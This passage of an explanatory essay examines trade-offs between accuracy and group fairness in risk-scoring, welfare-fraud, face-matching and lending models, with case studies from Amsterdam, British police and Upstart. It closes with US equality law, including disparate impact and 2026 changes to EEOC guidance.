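| Correct predictions | 74.2% | 65.9% | 76.5% | 75.9% |

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai welcome both the fall in false alarms and the rise in missed rearrests. They regard the extra missed rearrests as a correction, because police arrest Black people more readily than White people. They cite an estimate that an offence is more than twice as likely to lead to arrest if the offender is Black. In their view, the constraint does not reduce public safety as long as it corrects for no more bias than the arrest data contain.

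The statistical parity result is weak support for this. A model that rates everybody low risk satisfies statistical parity perfectly, and this one rated nearly everybody low risk. It rated only 14 of 621 Black defendants and 9 of 623 others high risk, and it missed 421 of the 441 people who were rearrested, so it would give a court almost no useful information.

Nobody measured actual reoffending, so the size of the correction is a guess. In net terms, the constraint moved 277 people from high to low risk, of whom 190 were rearrested. For the model to predict actual reoffending as accurately as before, at least 52 of those 190 would have to be innocent, even if none of the other 87 had reoffended.

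If police catch Black offenders more often than White offenders for the same conduct, the offenders missing from the records are mainly White, and a more accurate model would rate more White defendants as high risk. But the constrained model rated fewer people in both groups as high risk.

The equalised odds result is more persuasive. Accuracy in predicting rearrest fell by only about half a point. Among people who were not rearrested, the share rated high risk fell from 27% to 8% for Black defendants and from 10% to 3% for others. But missed rearrests rose by 110 while false alarms fell by 102, so the model had mostly become more lenient. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a needless detention is compared with a new offence, whereas both kinds of error lower the accuracy figure equally.

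### When the cost is real, and who pays it

An earlier mortgage study, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe, found a larger loss of accuracy. Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou trained a model on American mortgage decisions from 2019, then constrained it to approve Black and other applicants at similar rates. The gap in approval rates fell from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5. Approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and by about 6% for everyone else. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and by nearly 15 points for Black applicants, and the false positive rate rose by 362%.

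Approving borrowers who default would hurt both the lender and those borrowers. But the study's labels were past lenders' decisions, so a "false positive" was an approval of someone a lender had refused. Some of these people would have repaid, and the study can't show how many. It therefore shows a large departure from past lending practice, but not how much money would be lost.

Who bears the loss from reducing bias depends on the setting. Hardt and colleagues' hypothetical lender lost profit under equal opportunity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that equalising false positive rates in Broward County would lead to more people becoming victims of violent crime. In Ionescu and colleagues' medical simulations, reweighing led to missed diagnoses among the patients it was supposed to help.

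Leaving a system alone also harms people. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that people wrongly rated high risk already bear the burden of inaccurate predictions, and that they disproportionately belong to marginalised groups. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai would shift more of that burden to the companies that supply the models, which are better placed to improve them. That is a reasonable aim for errors that better data or design could prevent, but predictions about a person's future would still be uncertain.

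### Levelling down

Some losses of accuracy help nobody. Suppose a cancer screening model catches 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B. The hospital could close the gap by making the model catch more cancers in group B or miss more in group A. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call the second method "levelling down", which means making a system worse for the better-served group when this isn't needed to improve it for anyone else.

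Levelling down is different from sharing a limited resource. When Johnson County gives a place to a Black resident instead of a White one, one resident gains the place that the other loses. But when a hospital levels down by missing more cancers in group A, that does not help it find more in group B.

Reducing bias can make a model less accurate because most fairness measures record only the difference between groups. A model that is 70% accurate for every group scores the same as one that is 90% accurate for every group, and making a model worse is easier than making it better. This happened when a lottery was used to equalise a lender's error rates, and with many corrections to image and text models.

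Mittelstadt and colleagues object that levelling down harms people to improve a fairness measure, shows too little concern for everyone affected and wastes a chance to help disadvantaged groups. It also conflicts with several theories of justice, including those that give priority to the worst off and those on which everybody should have enough. They conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice.

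The case against making a system less accurate for one group to match its accuracy for another is strongest in medicine, where an accurate diagnosis is valuable whatever anyone else receives. It is weaker for jobs or university places, because people compete for them and one group's advantage is another's disadvantage. A defender might argue that a powerful group will demand a better system once it has to share the bad one, but some patients' cancers would go undetected in the meantime.

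### A minimum for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" instead. The organisation sets a minimum rate, such as catching 85% of cancers, and requires the model to reach it in every group. The hospital could do this by lowering the threshold for group B and keeping group A's the same. In the table, each group is assumed to have 10,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer.

| | Cancers caught in A | Cancers caught in B | Gap | Total missed |
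|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 70 | 20 points | 40 |
| Levelling down | 70 | 70 | None | 60 |
| Minimum of 85% | 90 | 85 | 5 points | 25 |

An auditor who looked only at the gap would choose the second row, which misses the most cancers.

Levelling up can also reduce overall accuracy. Suppose the lower threshold catches 15 more cancers in group B but sends another 400 healthy people for further tests. The model's overall accuracy then falls by about 2 percentage points. The hospital may still think this worthwhile, because a missed cancer is usually far worse than an unnecessary test. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here anyway, because a model that classified all 20,000 people as healthy would be 99% accurate.

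A minimum doesn't guarantee equality. A model that caught 99% of cancers in one group and 85% in the other would pass, so the hospital may want to limit the gap as well. It also has to decide how high to set the minimum, because one that is easy to meet may change nothing. If the model can't reach a reasonable minimum for one group without an unacceptable number of false alarms, the hospital needs better data or a different test for that group before it relies on the model.

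## What happened when organisations had to choose?

Real organisations choose with disputed labels and incomplete figures, often in private, whereas the hospital in the cancer example knew exactly how many cases each option would miss. Amsterdam's welfare department, the British police and the American lender Upstart each left enough of a public record for outsiders to follow what happened.

### Amsterdam's plan for fewer investigations

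When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of their investigations, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

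In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would eventually take over the caseworker's first check. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and to find errors in a larger share of the cases they investigated. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

They also wanted to avoid another scandal. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after officials using algorithmic risk profiles wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants.

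Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age. It also left out postcodes, because they can reveal ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature added to a score. Any application that scored above 0.56 would go for further investigation.

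The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations. City staff had decided which cases were "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that these decisions were partly subjective, so any prejudice among staff would have entered the labels.

The labels also covered only people the city had investigated because it already suspected them. More than half of the training records were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of the welfare population, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

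The city then had to choose a standard of fairness, and decided that wrongly flagged people should make up the same share of every group. Officials reasoned that needless investigations are a burden, which groups should share equally. They considered equalising precision instead, but thought it had too much to do with the model's efficiency.

### One model, biased in opposite directions

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked the city for the model's results by group and calculated several fairness measures for the first version.

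| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Which group does worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's standard) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch, which looks like bias against the non-Dutch. It is also correct to say that the same decisions look biased against the Dutch, because flagged Dutch applicants were more likely than flagged non-Dutch applicants to have nothing to investigate.

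Going by the percentages, the city judged that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones had something to investigate. With base rates that far apart, no imperfect model could have closed every gap between the two groups.

The city's own standard also does not give applicants with nothing to investigate the same protection in each group, because it divides wrongful flags by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did contain errors. Cutting wrongful flags among the non-Dutch from 17.68% to 13.70%, without losing any correct flags, would have matched the Dutch rate. But the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of the Dutch. Only 28% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants would have been wrong, compared with 40% for the Dutch, doubling the gap in the last row.

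### The correction and the pilot

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged cases to see which flags were right, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. On most measures it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

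The team knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't fix this bias, so they reweighted the training data to weaken the link between having a non-Western nationality and being labelled as worth investigating.

This worked by the city's standard, since the model now wrongly flagged nearly the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. But the gap in precision had grown substantially. Lighthouse Reports calls such a result mathematically guaranteed, although better data can sometimes narrow both gaps at once.

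The team had corrected only for nationality, and men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighing widened that gap. The city never noticed because it hadn't checked whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials that the correction could miss biases against other groups, such as migrant women.

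The pilot in mid-2023 covered nearly 1,600 real applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates it to June to August, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register gives April to July.) This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly any better at finding cases worth investigating. The bias had also changed direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

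The extra flags are easier to explain than the reversal. A model trained on data in which half the cases are suspicious will rate many new cases as suspicious, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Some of the reversal may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a 22% difference between the sexes would be about 3 percentage points, and an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. But most of the gaps between groups reversed, so chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole result. The city's investigators also decided which flags were wrong, so any bias in their judgements would appear in the figures as bias in the model.

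Lighthouse Reports also has some doubts about the data. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals. It could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

### Back to the caseworkers

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project manager, Paul de Koning, and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultants Deloitte.

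When Amsterdam stopped the pilot, it replaced a biased model with caseworkers it knew to be biased against the same groups. The city had tested its caseworkers for bias before the pilot, which was unusual. It found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, as the corrected model did in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that the city's choice was "a bit like no decision".

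There is still a reasonable case for stopping. The model was not clearly more accurate than the caseworkers, and it was sending more people to investigators. If both systems are biased and the new one is no better at the job, the city has little reason to pay for it. The decision would have been much harder if the model had flagged half as many people as the caseworkers while keeping the same bias.

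Some people had rejected the choice between the model and the caseworkers from the start. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its feedback led the city to use fewer features and drop age. In March 2022 it called for the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. De Zwart asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied, since a wrong flag would then lead to an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation.

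### Face matching on the Police National Database

British police forces use face matching when they have a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera or a phone. Software made by Cognitec compares the picture with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database and lists the people whose similarity scores are above a threshold. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

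People in the database are most at risk from a mistake. If the software returns the wrong person, they may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with.

The government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) to find out how often this happens. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with similar numbers from each ethnic group and sex. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not, for whom any match was a false positive.

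| Threshold | Correct person found | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false positives 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women. Young people also had more false positives than people over 41.

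The table shows why a ratio between groups can mislead. The false positive rate was about four times as high for Black people as for White people at a threshold of 0.70, and more than 100 times as high at 0.80. Yet Black people were much better off at 0.80, where their false positive rate was 5.5% instead of 51%. The ratio rose because false positives for White people had almost disappeared. An organisation that tried to minimise the ratio would choose 0.70 over 0.80, although 0.70 was worse for everyone in the database.

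A threshold of 0.90 removed all false positives in the test, but created a different gap. The software found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the White people and 87% of the Black people. When it misses someone, the police fail to identify a suspect or a missing person.

The exact figures are uncertain. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, each photographed several times, so one woman who closely resembles somebody in the database could account for many false positives. The photographs were also better than most security camera footage.

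Bias also depends on who the police search for, because the software mostly returns people of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the picture. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the police searched for the same mix of people they arrest. The first column below comes from the arrest numbers it used, and the second shows who would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.70.

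| | Share of arrests | Share of top false matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

White men would still be the largest group among the false matches, because the police arrest so many of them. But Asian men's share of the false matches would be almost four times their share of arrests. If police searched for ethnic minority suspects more often than arrest figures suggest, the imbalance would grow, however good the software was.

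### A month at the higher threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, when they received the laboratory's earlier findings. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy between forces, ordered that the threshold be raised to a level that made the bias much smaller. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. Wilding and Boffey made this public more than a year later in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation based on the council's documents.

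The documents acknowledged that the higher threshold significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but also cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a "once effective tactic" now produced results of little use.

At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. A possible match is useful only if it includes the right person, and the published figures do not show how many correct matches the police lost.

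On a rough estimate from the laboratory's tests, the police lost mostly false leads. Suppose the higher threshold still found at least 92% of the people who were in the database, as 0.90 did in the tests. Since only 14 in every 100 searches returned anything, at most about 15 in 100 can have been for somebody in the database. Of the 56 in every 100 searches that used to return a possible match, at least 41 would therefore have returned only the wrong people.

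However, police pictures are often dark or blurred, which also lowers the scores of correct matches. A strict threshold might therefore have missed many real suspects, as the forces feared. The police could have found out by rerunning pictures from a sample of solved cases at both thresholds and counting how often each returned the offender. Without such a count, nobody can say how much crime-solving the police preserved by accepting more bias.

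The Home Office, which is responsible for policing, and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test results states that at the police setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The Home Office says the bias at this setting occurs in "a limited set of circumstances", which apparently include searches for Black women. At a threshold of 0.80, about one in ten of those searches would return a false match.

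The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the algorithm, it can search accurately at settings where performance does not vary significantly between groups. If it does as well on real police pictures, it would largely remove the need for the trade-off. But the summary allows the police to change the settings later, and a change of settings restored the bias in 2024.

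Meanwhile, police forces have been running more face searches. In 2025 HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, urged them to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing an investigation, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a company that sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectorate for a figure of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. It adds that 74% of these returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the threshold went up. If the two percentages count the same kind of search, the police are now accepting a higher rate of possible matches than they did before they learned of the bias.

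### Does human review catch the errors?

The police and the Home Office defend the system by saying that people check its results. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then reviews any match and looks for other evidence. The Home Office says that the software makes no decisions and that a match is intelligence, not evidence. Amsterdam made a similar argument for Smart Check. One employee would check whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second would investigate it and a third would make the final decision.

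Review can reduce harm. Suppose reviewers reject 95% of false matches. At a threshold of 0.80, 10,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database would produce 990 false matches, and about 50 would remain after review. The same number of searches for White women would produce about 10 false matches, and fewer than one would remain. Far fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but the rate would still be about 100 times as high for Black women. To reduce the disparity, reviewers would have to catch a larger share of the errors in the groups where the software makes more of them.

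Human reviewers may not reliably correct a biased system's mistakes. Facial recognition software searches millions of photographs for the most similar faces, so the people it wrongly identifies tend to look like the suspect. Reviewers may also share the system's bias. In hiring experiments, participants copied a biased system's preferences, and Amsterdam's own test found bias in the caseworkers. Reviewers who see only the cases a system flags also cannot correct the ones it misses.

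The laboratory excluded human checks from its evaluation, and the Home Office's summary gives no figure for how many false matches the reviewers reject. The police chiefs' documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. That is some evidence that review works, but the documents can't show how many people the police questioned by mistake.

The Home Office asked the inspectorate to examine the safeguards, and its report appeared in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, lists the main findings:

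- Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence.
- Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a match.
- In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action.
- Some users submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces in them.
- The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

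CaraComp adds that police forces did not always record their face searches. This makes the absence of reported wrongful arrests weaker evidence, because a mistaken arrest cannot be traced to a search that no one recorded.

The inspectors found serious over-reliance in only a small number of cases, so the findings do not show that human review usually fails. But the Home Office had said the police could safely keep using biased software because of human review, and for that, review has to work nearly every time. Pete Fussey, a criminologist who used to advise the police on facial recognition, said the report gave examples of investigators accepting the computer's suggestions without further checks.

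A useful review process would test the operators as well as the software. A police force could regularly slip known false matches into the review queue, record how often operators accept them, and compare the results by ethnicity and sex. If operators accepted 2% of false matches for White men and 10% for Black women, the force would know that review was making the disparity worse.

### Upstart and the price of a fairer model

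Upstart's model, which helps partner banks decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate, used information about applicants' education to predict repayment. It became controversial in 2020, when the Student Borrower Protection Center, an American advocacy group, reported that Upstart would charge a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, more than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University.

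That December, Upstart agreed to an independent review with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. The law firm Relman Colfax became the monitor and published a series of reports, the last in March 2024. The firm found that the model approved Black applicants less often than White applicants, and it looked for less discriminatory alternatives.

The monitor and Upstart agreed that lenders should search for fairer models. They could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up to use one, and the monitorship ended without a resolution.

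An invented example shows why the choice is difficult. Suppose a lender makes 20,000 loans a year and 5% of its borrowers default. A fairer model would approve 500 more Black applicants in place of other applicants, but it would raise the default rate to 5.1%, or 20 more defaults a year. If each default costs the lender $6,000, the fairer model costs $120,000 a year, or $240 for each additional Black borrower.

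One rule would be to ignore any loss of accuracy too small to distinguish from chance. With 20,000 loans, the measured default rate could easily be wrong by 0.3 percentage points, so a test would probably not reveal a difference of 0.1 points. Under this rule, the two models would count as equally accurate and the lender would have to use the fairer one. People who want lenders to take discrimination seriously can argue that a lender should not reject a fairer model over a loss it can't detect.

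The lender can reply that a loss may be real even if it is undetected. Small losses could add up if the lender accepts one each time it updates its model. Oddly, the rule would also require a lender with less data to accept larger losses than a lender with more, because less data makes results noisier.

The limit would make more sense if it were set in money or extra defaults and justified by what the additional loans are worth to the people who get them. The two sides would still disagree, but it would be clearer what they disagree about. The lender would have to explain why $240 is too much, or the monitor why it is not, and both would have to consider the 20 extra borrowers who default.

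### Was the trade-off open to challenge?

The organisations differed less in how biased their systems were than in how they handled the choice.

| | Amsterdam | British police | Upstart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it state the trade-off? | Yes. It chose one standard and gave a reason | Only in internal documents | Yes, but the two sides disagreed on the limit |
| Did it measure both sides? | Yes, and it tested its caseworkers too | It measured the bias, but published no count of correct matches lost | Yes, with an outside monitor |
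| Did it disclose the results? | Yes, including the model itself | Not until more than a year later | Yes, in the monitor's reports |
| Could outsiders challenge it? | They could object, but could not stop the pilot | Hardly, because few knew about it | The monitor could publish its objections, but Upstart kept the decision |

The police did worst on disclosure. The day after the laboratory's report came out, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard about the bias only the week before. It had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police throughout. The campaign group Liberty (2025) complained that police forces had for too long "set the terms" for using the technology.

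Secrecy also made the decision worse. The forces that wanted more leads complained to the police chiefs. People who might become suspects because of a false match did not know there was anything to complain about. The chiefs therefore heard detailed objections to the higher threshold and none to the lower one.

In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published a week before the inspectorate's report, the government promised legislation and an independent body with powers to enforce standards. Such a body could require forces to publish their threshold and their reasons for choosing it.

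Amsterdam was far more open, but it gave outsiders little power. Elected city council members heard about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start, after officials had worked on it for years. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. The Participation Council could improve the model but not reject it. The project eventually ended because the city itself had decided to test for bias and accuracy during the pilot, and to treat a bad result as a reason to stop.

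Openness also hurt Amsterdam, whose failure became internationally known because it had kept good records and shared them. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. An organisation that doesn't measure bias has no embarrassing figures to release. If journalists and politicians punish only the biases that organisations discover and disclose, other cities will learn that it is safer not to test for bias.

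The same applies to people who make decisions without a model. Amsterdam's caseworkers are once again screening every application. The city promised a report on bias among them but has postponed it several times.

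## What does the law require, permit and forbid?

Equality law forbids some ways of closing a gap between groups and can require an organisation to justify a gap it leaves open, but it rarely specifies a fairness measure or a maximum gap. American, European and British law share basic ideas, but they diverged further in 2026, when the US government rejected its long-standing interpretation of one of those ideas.

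### Treatment and impact in American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination at work by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it. Courts recognise two ways of breaking it:

- **Disparate treatment** means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as a model would if it deducted points from every woman.
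- **Disparate impact** means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without enough justification. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026), a law firm's note, gives the example of requiring staff to lift 100 pounds. The rule may exclude more women than men, so it is legal only if the business needs it.

Most biased models raise the second problem, because their developers leave race and sex out but proxy features remain.

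The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and a case now has three steps:

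1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity. This is the less discriminatory alternative, which a developer can look for by training many models.

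At the second step, an employer often relies on a validation study, which checks whether people with higher scores go on to do better work. If the study measures work in a biased way, as it may when it uses managers' ratings, its results will also be biased.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb for how large a disparity has to be. Agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

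Suppose a hiring tool advances 100 of 250 men (40%) and 60 of 200 women (30%). The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the 80% threshold. Advancing four more women, 64 in total, would have reached the threshold.

The rule is easy to apply but crude, as three other employers show:

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Ratio | Below four-fifths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 of 250 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 75% | Yes |
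| Small employer | 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 60% | Yes |
| Large employer | 4,200 of 10,000 (42%) | 3,500 of 10,000 (35%) | 83% | No |
| Lenient tool | 980 of 1,000 (98%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 92% | No |

The small employer fails badly, although selecting one more woman would bring its ratio to exactly 80%. The large employer passes, although chance could hardly explain a difference of 700 people. The lenient tool also passes, but it rejects women five times as often as men. The Guidelines partly addressed these problems by letting agencies act on smaller differences that were statistically and practically significant.

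In *Select Issues* (2023), the EEOC explained how to assess adverse impact in AI hiring tools. Several federal agencies confirmed in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing law covered automated systems, and they warned about historical bias, unrepresentative data and proxies for protected groups.

### Why an employer can't adjust scores by race

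Title VII forbids the employer with a ratio of 75% from lowering the threshold for women to make the selection rates match. Before 1991, the US Employment Service converted applicants' aptitude test scores into percentiles within their own racial group, so employers could receive different results for two people with the same raw score. Congress then made it illegal to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

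That rules out the separate group thresholds that Hardt and colleagues used to equalise error rates.

Changing the results after a test is also risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination, because the department lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose a disparate impact case. But the Court said employers may consider fairness to every group when they design a test.

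An employer faces less legal risk if it picks a better label or drops an unjustified feature before the tool scores any applicants than if it alters the results by race afterwards. Reweighing the training data uses race or sex to change how the model learns, but the model then applies the same rule to every applicant. Courts have not yet settled whether this counts as altering results by race.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

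In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the agency's approach to disparate impact was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, answered on 9 June that it was not.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but not equal outcomes. It says that because nearly every hiring practice affects some groups more than others, an employer that fears liability for these differences will change its decisions to improve its racial figures. The government would then be pushing employers to discriminate by race, which it may not do itself. New Haven, for example, risked a lawsuit if it kept the exam results but discriminated if it threw them out.

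The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" hidden intentional discrimination, but with three limits that make each step of a claim harder for applicants.

| Step | The 1978 Guidelines | The Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | An employer with an adverse impact looks for the part of its process responsible | The applicant proves that the challenged practice caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or other practices |
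| Business necessity | The employer validates the practice, with up to 34 "essential" items of documentation | Tests are presumed to be job-related, and need only be a rational way to serve a valid purpose |
| Alternative | The employer investigates alternatives as part of its validation | The applicant proves that an alternative is equally effective, taking cost into account |

On this reading, few AI hiring tools would be vulnerable, because a supplier can nearly always describe a plausible link between its score and the job. The third limit would also settle the kind of dispute that Upstart and its monitor left open, at least for employers. An employer may reject a fairer model if it costs more, or if its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable".

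The Office of Legal Counsel also considers even a race-neutral action to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Read literally, that could cover an employer that chooses one of two equally accurate models because it has a smaller racial gap. Yet under the third step, refusing that model can count against the employer. The Office of Legal Counsel does not explain how an employer can avoid both risks.

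Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, rejects the opinion. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) points out that the law forbids only unjustified impact and protects every group equally, so an employer with a job-related test has no need to favour anyone. In 2021 the EEOC used the doctrine to help women whom a company had rejected as truck drivers because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. Burrows thinks AI tools make this protection more important, because they can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain.

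This is a good answer to the claim that the law requires quotas, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about incentives. An employer may still adjust its numbers to avoid an expensive lawsuit that it would probably win.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion is weakest on *Griggs*, where the employer lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office argues that intent was at least a serious possibility, because the company had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair historical point, but the Court's stated reason was that Congress cared about the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives.

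The opinion may still prevail. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act as imposing liability only where there is a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel wants the same approach for Title VII. Burrows objects that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race to draw an electoral district, which has little in common with a race-neutral hiring rule.

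### Weaker federal enforcement, and the states' reply

The opinion does not bind courts, and rejected applicants can still sue. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that employers can still face liability for disparate impact. Another firm, Epstein Becker Green, calls the opinion "not an obituary" in a note titled *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

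They will get less help from the EEOC, which had already decided to stop investigating complaints based on disparate impact. It has since removed much of the surrounding framework:

- On 29 June it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).
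- In December it approved a final rule rescinding the 1978 Guidelines, as SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported. The vote on 8 December was 2–1 and covered the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026).
- On the same day it voted to end the yearly reports in which large companies gave the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers by job category.

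The National Law Review reported before the vote that the first of the December changes would not affect how other agencies use the Guidelines, and that the EEOC expected it to take effect in January 2027. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal government's personnel office had already dropped the Guidelines from its hiring rules in July, although agencies must still use job-related selection methods.

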